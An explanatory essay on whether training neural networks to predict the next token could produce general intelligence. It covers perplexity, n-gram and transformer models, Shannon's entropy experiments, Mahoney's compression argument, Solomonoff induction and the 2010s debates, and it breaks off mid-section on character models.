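# Could learning to predict sequences produce general intelligence? The argument, its conditions and the early doubts

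## What sequence models are and what they could do in the 2010s

A sequence model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next item of a sequence, given the items before it. The items can be anything that comes in an order, such as musical notes, pen strokes or letters. When the sequence is text, the program is called a language model and the items are called tokens, which can be characters, words or pieces of words. From about 2011 to 2020, a few researchers held that a neural network could become generally intelligent by training only to predict the next item, mostly in text. Most of their colleagues doubted it. Today's large language models grew out of the same task. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) attribute what these models learn about language solely to practice at predicting the next word.

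### Next-token prediction and how to score it

The chain rule of probability connects guessing one token with modelling a whole text. For a text of n tokens it reads:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The rule is exact, so a program that only predicts one token ahead still defines a probability for every possible sentence and book. The program can also write by picking the next token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process.

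Take the sentence "the cow gives milk" and some made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/16 | 4 |
| cow | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| gives | 1/16 | 4 |
| milk | 1/4 | 2 |

The surprise of a token is −log₂ of its probability, or the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the sentence a probability of about one in a million. Adding the four surprises gives 20 bits. The loss is the average, 5 bits per token. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats instead; 5 bits are about 3.5 nats.) The sentence has 18 characters including spaces, so the loss is also 1.11 bits per character. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, here 2⁵ = 32, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 32 equally likely words. If a better model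 gave "milk" a probability of 1/2, the total would drop to 19 bits, the loss to 4.75 and the perplexity to about 27. Training makes many small adjustments to the model to lower its loss on one body of text, but a fair test uses other text that the developers held back.

Bits per character also measure compression, because a good predictor can give short codes to likely continuations. *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (Mikolov, 2012), a talk at Google, expressed this as an equation in which a data compressor is a predictor plus arithmetic coding (a method for turning probabilities into codes of nearly ideal length). An uncompressed text file uses 8 bits per character. On a 1.7-gigabyte file of text from a broadcast-news task, the common program gzip needed 2.72 bits per character and Mikolov's neural network needed 1.21, a little under the 1.3 that Claude Shannon had estimated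 as an upper bound for English.

No model can reduce the loss to zero, because the text so far rarely determines what comes next. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows the true probabilities. A "perfect predictor" is therefore one whose probabilities are exactly right, though it will still guess many words wrong.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. They also warn that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance in a system that uses the model, though it usually helps.

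### N-grams, recurrent networks and transformers

The simplest language model is a table of counts. An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often each candidate followed the previous n−1 words in the training text. In one small collection of questions to a restaurant guide, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" comes next 827 times, so a two-word model gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". More context improves the predictions. When Jurafsky and Martin trained three such models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity fell from 962 with no context to 170 with one preceding word and 109 with two. But as the context grows, there are soon too many possible sequences for any text to cover. Shakespeare used 29,066 different words, which allows some 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, and his works contain fewer than 900,000 words. Engineers used counts from shorter contexts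 when longer ones were missing, and seldom went beyond five-word sequences. N-gram models also ignore similarities between words. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" ought to make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, but in an n-gram model it hardly does.

A recurrent network replaces the table with a running memory. Like any neural network it is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, the weights, and training nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. The network takes in one token at a time and combines it with its hidden state, a list of numbers left over from the previous step:

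hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the new token, hₜ₋₁ is the old state, and W, U and b are weights, which are the same at every step. The tanh function squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The network computes the probabilities of the next token from the new state hₜ. The state has a fixed size however long the text gets. In principle, something from the first sentence can affect the thousandth, but in practice the training signal fades over many steps, and these networks were hard to train. The usual remedy was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 variant with memory cells. Three gates control each cell. One scales what goes in, another scales what comes out, and a "forget" gate controls how much of the old content stays. In *Generating Sequences with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves applied LSTMs to Wikipedia text and to pen movements recorded from a whiteboard, generating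 handwriting by predicting one point after another.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, does without the running memory. At each position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to that point, converts the matches into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to mix the values:

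Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax produces the shares. In the example sentence, the position of "gives" can draw directly on "cow" to predict "milk", and could do so just as directly if a hundred words separated "cow" from "gives". A mask hides later positions, so the network cannot use the word it is supposed to predict. The comparison ignores order, so numbers added to each token record its position.

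Transformers are faster to train than recurrent networks. A recurrent network must compute its states in order, whereas a transformer can train on every position of a text at once, which suits modern chips. However, the transformer compares all pairs of positions, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation, with one half that reads the source sentence and another that writes the output. The GPT models later kept only the half that writes.

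### Pretraining, fine-tuning and training by reward

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses large amounts of raw data without targeting a particular task. Language models are pretrained to predict the next token. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers. Fine-tuning then continues training the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples of a task that people want done.

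Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, tried this with LSTMs. They trained a network to predict the next word of film reviews, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 labelled examples to sort reviews into positive and negative. An LSTM that started from random weights got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong, while the pretrained one got 7.64% or 8.98% wrong (the paper gives both figures). On a smaller set of one-sentence reviews, next-word pretraining slightly raised the error rate, from 20.3% to 21.7%. Another kind of pretraining, in which the network reads a whole review and then reproduces it, beat next-word prediction on both sets. Dai and Le suggested that prediction was perhaps "a short-term objective", so that the hidden state captured only what it needed for the next few words. That was a reasonable guess on the evidence of 2015, but next-token prediction became the standard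 first stage for large language models. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) extended the method to systems that turn one sequence into another, such as translators, by training one language model on input text and another on output text, then using their weights to start the two halves of the system.

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of imitating given text. A person or an automatic check scores each result, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Developers of current models add this stage after pretraining. This makes the original idea harder to judge, because prediction alone may not explain why a 2026 model can solve a hard problem. However, reward can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes occasionally, and at first those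 come from pretraining.

### From small experiments to GPT-3

Researchers tried the idea long before they had machines that could make it work. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, with a vocabulary of 29. The input did not label words by grammatical category, but the network's internal states fell into groups that matched nouns and verbs, and within the nouns, animate and inanimate things. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues represented each word as a learned list of 30 to 100 numbers, so that what a model learned about the word "cat" could also apply to "dog". Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, applied recurrent networks to speech recognition. Dai and Le's pretraining experiments followed in 2015 and the transformer in 2017. OpenAI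 then combined the transformer with pretraining on next-token prediction in GPT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), each successor more than ten times the size of the one before. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

### What language models were for

Around 2011 to 2016, a language model was usually one part of a larger system. In a speech recogniser, for example, one component turned sound into a list of candidate transcriptions, and the language model helped pick the most plausible, such as "I will be back soonish" rather than "I will be bassoon dish". In one of Mikolov's examples, a five-word n-gram model produced "the unit increased against the dollar", and a recurrent network corrected "unit" to "yen".

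Researchers measured progress by how much the models improved speech recognition and translation. In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues reported about 18% fewer wrong words on *Wall Street Journal* speech. Mikolov reported in 2012 that using a recurrent network to re-rank candidate translations raised the score on one Chinese-to-English test from 33.0 to 34.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. *RNNLM*, by Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues, presented a free toolkit for improving existing speech and translation systems. *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) named file compression and helping people with physical disabilities enter text as practical uses for a better character model.

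These gains of a few points were useful, but they came in components that never had to answer a question or carry out an instruction. The text that the models wrote on their own did not suggest they were on the way to general intelligence. Sutskever and colleagues trained theirs for five days on eight graphics processors, a great deal of computing at the time, and prompted it with "The meaning of life is". It continued, "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". That was the most intriguing sample from fewer than ten runs. The spelling and much of the grammar were right, which surprised the researchers, but the text made no sense.

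So general intelligence was an odd thing to expect from sequence models, and even people who did expect something of them could sound unsure. Mikolov told the Google audience that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, can in principle be treated as a language modelling problem, because a good enough model would give high probability to the right replies. After some fifty slides of improvements over n-grams, he asked whether any of this had brought "intelligent language models" closer, and noted that recurrent networks still could not efficiently describe many simple patterns in language.

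### Two separate questions

"General intelligence" has many definitions. A workable one is the ability to learn and perform about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person can, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program doesn't qualify because its range is too narrow, nor does a system that has only memorised the answers to every past examination, because it can't handle unfamiliar questions. A machine could meet this definition without being conscious, having a body, or acquiring its abilities the way people do.

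The claim about sequence models raises two questions. The first is whether a perfect predictor of human text, with the lowest possible loss, would be generally intelligent. This is a question of principle, and no amount of computing bears on it directly. The second is whether an affordable training run on existing text would get close enough to that loss for general intelligence to appear. A person can answer yes to the first and no to the second, and separating them makes much of the disagreement in the 2010s easier to understand.

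"Near enough" is also hard to judge, because the loss is an average over all predictions. A model that cannot multiply will do badly on the last number in "17 times 24 is 408" but well on nearly everything else in a library, so learning arithmetic would barely improve its loss. Most of the early gains come from spelling, common words and stock phrases. We cannot learn from the chain rule how much ability depends on removing the last small fraction of a bit of loss, or whether training would ever get that far.

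## The argument that perfect prediction requires intelligence

The idea that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent is older than modern neural networks, and much of it comes from people who worked on file compression. Written text contains arithmetic, gossip, recipes, legal reasoning and reports of experiments. A program that always gave the correct probability of each continuation would need whatever knowledge and reasoning go into writing these. Turning this intuition into an argument takes several steps, some of them theorems and others closer to conjectures.

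### Shannon's guessing game

The link between prediction and compression, which Mikolov wrote as an equation, is a theorem. Arithmetic coding lines up all possible texts in alphabetical order between 0 and 1 and gives each a segment as wide as its probability. The sender transmits the shortest binary fraction that falls in the text's segment. "The cow gives milk", which has 20 bits of surprise, takes about 20 binary digits. A receiver with the same model finds the text whose segment contains that fraction. Likely texts have wide segments and therefore short codes, and no other method produces noticeably shorter codes on average.

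In 1951 Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, tried to measure how far English could be compressed. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Letter frequencies reduce that to 4.14 bits, knowing the preceding letter to 3.56, and knowing the preceding two to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences of letters, so he used a person as the model instead. He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language has implicitly learned its statistics.

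The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, trying each character until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight. Most of the misses fell at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible. Shannon pointed out that a list of how many guesses each character took contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into text. The numbers compress well because most of them are 1.

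For his main experiment Shannon took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no context, the best first guess (a space) is right 18% of the time. With 100 preceding characters to go on, the subject's first guess was right in 80 cases out of 100. If p_r is the share of characters that took r guesses, the entropy H in bits per character lies between two sums:

Σ r (p_r − p_{r+1}) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ p_r log₂ (1/p_r)

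The upper bound is the number of bits needed per character to encode the guess numbers according to how common each is. The bounds differ because guesses show how a person ranks the letters but not how confident they are. Someone who guesses "e" first may be 90% sure or 30% sure. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the compression researcher Matt Mahoney gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. His own estimate is about 1 bit, plus a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation.

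### From compression to the imitation game

Shannon was measuring English and made no claim about machine intelligence in that experiment. Mahoney supplied the missing step, years before Mikolov made the same point about the Turing test. Alan Turing's own version of the test, the imitation game, has a judge who exchanges typed messages with both a person and a machine. Let q be the conversation so far, ending in a question, and let a be a possible answer. A machine that knows the probability P of every string that people might write can compute

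P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and draw its answer from this distribution. Its answers then vary exactly as a person's would, and the judge has nothing to go on. In other words, answering a question is a case of predicting how a text continues.

Mahoney's derivation assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, although no two people do. He argues that dropping this assumption only helps the machine, because judges expect people to differ and will attribute small deviations to personality. A judge who doesn't notice that an answer is odd also can't count it against the machine.

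In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney had gone further and argued that ideal compression is harder than the imitation game. To see why, suppose that people answer "How are you?" with "fine" 70% of the time and "not bad" 30% of the time, and that the judge knows this. The human contestant's answers surprise the judge by 0.88 bits on average. A machine that always says "fine" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so a judge who looks for the more expected answers will take the machine for the human, even though its distribution of answers is wrong. A compressor that gave "fine" a probability of 100% would fail, because it would have no code for "not bad".

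He also tested seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and a Thomas Hardy novel. The best reached 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character, well above Shannon's upper bound of 1.3. When he swapped words or phrases to break the grammar and sense of the text, compression worsened more for the better programs than for the worse ones, which suggests that the better programs had been using some of that structure. This is modest evidence for the argument.

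One objection is that people are intelligent but very bad at compressing files. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". They can't compress files because a decompressor must reproduce the compressor's probabilities exactly, and brains are too noisy for that. Another objection is that people learn much of what they know by looking and touching. Mahoney answers that a blind person can say what colour the sky is, having heard it from others, and that text can teach anything a typed test can check. This seems right for conversation, but Mahoney accepts that the argument doesn't cover recognising a face or learning to swim.

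The idea led to a competition, the Hutter Prize. Jim Bowery suggested compressing text from Wikipedia, and Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, funded the prize. The rules count the size of the decompression program along with the compressed file, since an entrant could otherwise hide the whole text in the program. Mahoney wrote that nobody knew whether all this would lead to AI.

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton repeated the idea in 2011, in the paper whose network continued "The meaning of life is" with correctly spelled but meaningless text. In the same year, Ronan Collobert and colleagues estimated that people predict text better than simple n-gram models by 0.2 bits per character, and questioned whether a learner could pick up grammar and the nature of the world from such a small difference. This is a good question that cannot be answered with Mahoney's formula.

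### Solomonoff induction

Mahoney's argument starts from a machine that already knows P. Ray Solomonoff's theory of 1964 deals with a machine that has to learn it. Solomonoff induction considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data, and gives shorter programs more weight. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, defines it by imagining a universal computer that receives coin flips as its input. The weight of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

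M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over all programs p that make the computer print x, possibly followed by something else, and |p| is the length of p in bits. It leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. The predicted probability that the next symbol is y is again a ratio, M(xy)/M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. "Print 01 forever" is a short program. A program that prints 01 four times and then switches to zeros has to specify where to switch, so it is longer and has less weight. The method therefore gives most of the probability to another 0 followed by a 1, and a little to the alternatives. As data come in, programs that made wrong predictions drop out of the sum.

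The striking part is the guarantee. Let μ be the true source of the data, and suppose only that some program can compute its probabilities. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. Since that program is itself in the mixture, M(x) can never fall below μ(x) by more than a fixed factor, which is roughly 2^(−K(μ)). Taking logarithms turns the factor into a sum:

total surprise under M ≤ total surprise under μ + K(μ) + constant

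If the rules of the source fit into 1,000 bits, the method wastes about 1,000 bits over the whole sequence, however long it runs, plus a constant that depends on the choice of computer. After that, it predicts about as well as someone who knew the rules from the start. There is a matching bound on the error in the probabilities themselves:

Σ_t E[(M(0 | x₁…x_t) − μ(0 | x₁…x_t))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + c

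The symbols are bits, and E is the average over sequences from the source. The sum on the left has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

No computer can carry this out. To find M(x) exactly, it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs eventually print x, and no general method can distinguish a program that will print something from one that will run forever without printing anything. Running more programs for longer gives better lower bounds on M(x), but there is no general way to tell when to stop. The length of the shortest program for a given string can't be computed either, for a related reason, which Mahoney proves in a few lines. If a computer could calculate that length, a program much shorter than 10,000 bits could search for the first string that needs at least 10,000 bits and print it, which would contradict the string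 needing that many.

Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, seeks reward in an unknown environment by assuming that the shortest program consistent with its experience controls that environment. Mahoney took this as proof that compression and general intelligence are the same problem. The theory does show that a single method can, in principle, learn any regularity a computer can express. If a computer could in principle simulate the people who write text, then human text has a K(μ) too, but nobody knows how large it is.

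### Whether language models approximate it

Language models cannot perform Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, but they might approximate it. That would help to explain why they learn so many different things from one objective. Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed this hypothesis in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*. They cited proofs that transformers can emulate any computer program, given enough memory and precision. They also cited evidence against the hypothesis, including experiments in which transformers did worse on tasks that need more powerful kinds of computation. In another experiment, transformers trained on the output of random programs predicted well up to the sequence length used in training, but on longer sequences they often did worse than any other network tested.

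In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claimed to prove that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They treated the model as part of a program that reproduces a text. The program consists of the model's weights, the compressed text, a count of decoding steps, and a random seed for the text the model generates afterwards. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and therefore the program, and a shorter program contributes more to Solomonoff's sum.

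The weights are a problem for this argument because they take up far more room than most texts. Wan and Mei leave them out of the count by building them into the universal computer, on the grounds that they no longer change after training. Solomonoff's theory allows any universal computer, but the choice can add a constant to the count, and here that constant is the size of the model. A billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits. By the same reasoning, a table of five-word counts would also qualify as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The proof gives only a lower bound that any predictor satisfies, and it does not establish how tight the bound is.

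Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the claim. They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the constructed weighting is already close to Solomonoff's, which is most of what needed proving. They argue that next-token training fits whatever probabilities are in the data, and that nothing in the objective favours short programs. They also compared 26 models from five families with a simple predictor that counts how often each digit has appeared, using digit sequences drawn from a class of 177,591 small programs. If a mixture gives a tenth of its weight to such a predictor, its total loss can never exceed the predictor's by more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model's total loss was 4.5 bits higher than the counting method's, the median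 model's was 36.5 bits higher and the worst model's was 128 bits higher.

That is a poor result, though the test is a little unfair. The models learned from text, in which the output of tiny random programs is rare, and the largest had 35 billion weights, a fifth as many as GPT-3. Three of them levelled off at 7 to 13 bits over 256 digits, as a real mixture would if it gave the counting method a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,000. On the literal question, Zenil and colleagues have the better case, since nobody has shown that ordinary training yields anything like Solomonoff's weighting. But the argument for intelligence doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction, which people don't perform either. Mahoney's machine has to predict human text, however it learned to do so.

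### Matching people on average

Computer science has many universal methods that nobody can use in practice. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) mentions AIXI and an algorithm said to be the fastest possible for all problems, whose constant factors would require a computer larger than the universe. He found the argument from prediction "logically impeccable", but for years it did not convince him because it felt like a magic trick that produced intelligence from some information theory and a human benchmark.

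The human benchmark is the weakest part of the argument that a model with a loss as low as a person's must understand text as well as a person. A 1996 model reached 1.22 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range for humans, but it was plainly not intelligent. Mahoney (2000) noted this problem in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* and attributed it to uncertainty in the human figure. No one compared models and people directly for another two decades.

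Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built an online game in which 60 people read random web text and guessed each next token. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap came from the odd way in which models split text into tokens, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words.

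Guessing the top token isn't quite what models are trained to do, so a further experiment estimated people's perplexity. Since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from the smallest GPT-2, and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first was the real one. The researchers estimated human perplexity from 1,640 such comparisons by 54 people, and they scored the models in the same way. People did worse than GPT-2. The abstract names the large version of GPT-2, but the description of the method lists only the small and medium ones. This result is less certain than the first because it covers 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and the method gives a worse score to anyone who is bad at expressing confidence as a number. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that human perplexity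 is high but didn't claim to know its value.

An earlier estimate had humans predicting text better than GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to a study that fitted a curve to people's ratings of sentences written by much weaker models, then extended the curve far beyond the data. They gave the estimate little weight, which seems reasonable.

GPT-2 could not stay coherent for a page or reliably do arithmetic, yet it predicted text better than people. Matching the average human loss therefore proves very little about a model's intelligence. The researchers' explanation is that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must estimate the probability of every continuation, including those with rare surnames or web page conventions. A model can lower its loss a great deal on such details, which can offset its failures in reasoning.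 Branwen makes a similar point about pronouns. He estimates that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than at random, improves a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

Only reaching the exact minimum loss avoids this problem. A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for every difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the penalty is zero, the model's probabilities are correct for every string that people ever write. But a model with a penalty just above zero can still fail in rare cases, such as the multiplication in the earlier example, because rare failures hardly raise the average loss.

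Branwen's version of the premise is stronger. He asks what a model would lack if it predicted the next character as well as a person could "for every string". That includes strings a suspicious judge would choose, such as sums nobody has written down before and stories with a twist that depends on who knew what. A model that could predict all of these that well could do any job that consists of writing text, and it would be unreasonable to deny that it had general intelligence. But this premise comes close to containing the conclusion. The argument's other claim is that reducing the loss to its minimum would make the premise true, at least for the strings that people write.

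### Whether learning from human data is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argued that no learner can get anywhere near that point. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on what people do in different situations and free use of any learning method, present or future. The engineer looks for a program A, no longer than some limit, that meets this condition:

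Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. So the program only has to behave like a person slightly more often than a random choice would, and the engineer may even fail most of the time.

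The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Someone is given samples of labelled data and promised that either a small program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could solve this problem by running the method on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. Under standard assumptions, no fast method for the problem exists, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have one either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour grow astronomically with the complexity of the situations, and that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys".

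*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a reply published in the same journal in 2026, identifies a gap in the argument. The argument starts with data from human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore establishes that every learner fails on some such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A standard example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to look random. The proof doesn't show that human behaviour is also impossible to learn. If the reasoning worked, the same proof with photographs in place of behaviour would show that no machine can learn to sort the images of ImageNet, a well-known collection, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

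The reply succeeds, but it leaves the matter open, as Guerzhoy says, because showing that a proof fails doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Evidence from web text, however, counts against the pessimists. Choosing the next token is a human behaviour with some 50,000 options, and GPT-3 matched the writer's choice more than half the time. One success at a fixed length doesn't refute a theorem about how the required computation grows with n, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no learned program approximates human behaviour even loosely.

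*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts other doubts about language models by type. Surprisingly many of them can be tested by experiment because they are claims that a network couldn't learn something from a feasible amount of data, even though some sound like claims about what a network could ever represent.

### Whether human text sets a ceiling

In a short 2023 essay, *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that learning only to predict what people write doesn't limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and puts down 8,633 first. The predictor sees 8,633 and has to find the factors. Similarly, a scientist runs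 an experiment and reports the result, while a predictor who has read only the description of the method has to work out what happened. Yudkowsky didn't expect a model to factor large numbers like this, but he saw nothing in the task that would keep a model from improving once it matched the writer.

The game with web text slightly supports his view, since models passed people at next-token prediction years before they could write as well as people.

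However, a perfect predictor that samples its continuations would make people's mistakes as often as people do. Zenil and colleagues show that a model trained only to imitate a distribution can at best reproduce it. They discuss models that learn from their own output, but the same mathematics applies to human text. If most people get a question wrong, the predictor will usually get it wrong too. If someone asks it for a proof that no mathematician has been able to find, it will most likely continue with a failed attempt or a change of subject.

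Both sides can be right, because one is talking about what the model must be able to work out and the other about what it writes. One way to bring its answers closer to its ability is to always give the most likely answer, as Mahoney's machine does. If 60% of people get a sum right and the rest make scattered errors, that machine is right every time. Training by reward is a stronger method, since it favours answers that work over typical ones. Zenil and colleagues would reasonably say that the reward is then part of the learning system and deserves some of the credit. Yudkowsky's case is weaker in practice, because learning to factor numbers or foresee the results of experiments would lower the loss only minutely, and a model could come very close to the minimum without learning either. Training on prediction doesn't limit a model to human ability, but it isn't guaranteed to take the model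 further.

### How the argument could be sound and still fail

By 2020, a person could accept that a perfect predictor would be intelligent and still expect the idea to produce nothing. Just after the release of GPT-3, Branwen listed the ways the idea could have failed in practice.

Logic and common sense affect only a few words here and there, so a model might need petabytes of text to learn them, which is more than exists. The models might be too small to learn anything except surface patterns, and might improve so slowly with size that they would have to grow by an absurd factor (Branwen says a hundred orders of magnitude). Abstraction might require a different kind of network, in which case the existing ones would level off at poor performance. Or training might run smoothly, but the model might only store more and more facts and phrases, because each lowered the loss a little, and never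 learn to reason.

None of these possibilities contradicts Shannon, Solomonoff or Mahoney, and no one could rule them out by reasoning about perfect predictors. After seeing GPT-3, Branwen concluded that the method had worked after all, and that even recurrent networks would probably have succeeded with enough data and computing power. He knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, the point at which it would begin to work.

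## Whether training would go beyond surface patterns in text

One of the failures on Branwen's list was that training might never go beyond surface patterns in the text. Sutskever and colleagues had described the same problem in 2011. A model can compress text well by learning vocabulary, grammar and shallow associations, such as "milk" appearing soon after "cow". They wrote that past a certain point, any improvement must come from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning.

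### How little a correct inference saves

A model makes most of its progress early. Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives rough figures for what a model has learned at each stage:

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, since every possible byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
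| Under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences can pass for a person's |

By the time a model's sentences start to make sense, its prediction loss has already fallen from 8 bits per byte to 2. Everything that looks like understanding has to come from reducing those last 2 bits, part of which is entropy that no model can remove.

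Branwen's pronoun example shows how small the remaining gains are. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random gives the correct letter a probability of 1/2. Its loss there is 1 bit higher than that of a model that gives that letter a probability of 1. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is 0.014 bits per character. Few sentences contain such a choice, so the average difference across ordinary text is smaller. If one comes up every 1,000 characters, the difference is 0.001 bits per character.

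Inferences over longer distances lower the average loss even less. Suppose a woman in a novel leaves her bag on a train, and 5,000 characters later she is standing at her front door without her keys. A model that uses only the last few words might give "keys" a probability of 1/16, while one that connects the door with the bag might give it 1/2. That saves 3 bits, or 0.0006 bits per character. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2016) tested character models on about 300,000 characters of *War and Peace* and put the sampling error of each score at up to 0.004 nats, or about 0.006 bits. Someone watching the loss could easily miss a model starting to make such inferences. A small network might never learn to make them, because using its capacity to store another few hundred surnames would lower its loss more.

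There is reason to expect the model to learn the rare cases anyway, because each prediction produces its own correction to the weights. A word that the model thought unlikely produces a large correction, even if it adds little to the average error. Once the model has learned the common patterns, they produce hardly any correction, so the hard cases account for more of the remaining correction. Words that nobody could have predicted also produce large corrections, but these mostly cancel out, while the corrections from a real regularity add up if the text contains enough examples of it.

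Branwen argues that a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so memorising is easier at first. With enough text, the list of sums would take more space than the method, and Branwen expected the model to switch to the method at that point, perhaps abruptly. All the early tests used small models, and if Branwen is right, a small model trained on little text would seem to confirm the worry that training captures only surface patterns, whatever a larger model might do.

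### Brackets, Shakespeare and source code

The 2011 network had 4.9 million weights and trained on about 100 million characters at a time. Sutskever and colleagues compared it with two other systems on Wikipedia text, measuring bits per character, where lower is better. The network scored 1.60. The sequence memoizer, a statistical model that predicts from what followed similar contexts earlier, scored 1.66. PAQ, a compression program that blends many predictors, some of which work with whole words, scored 1.51.

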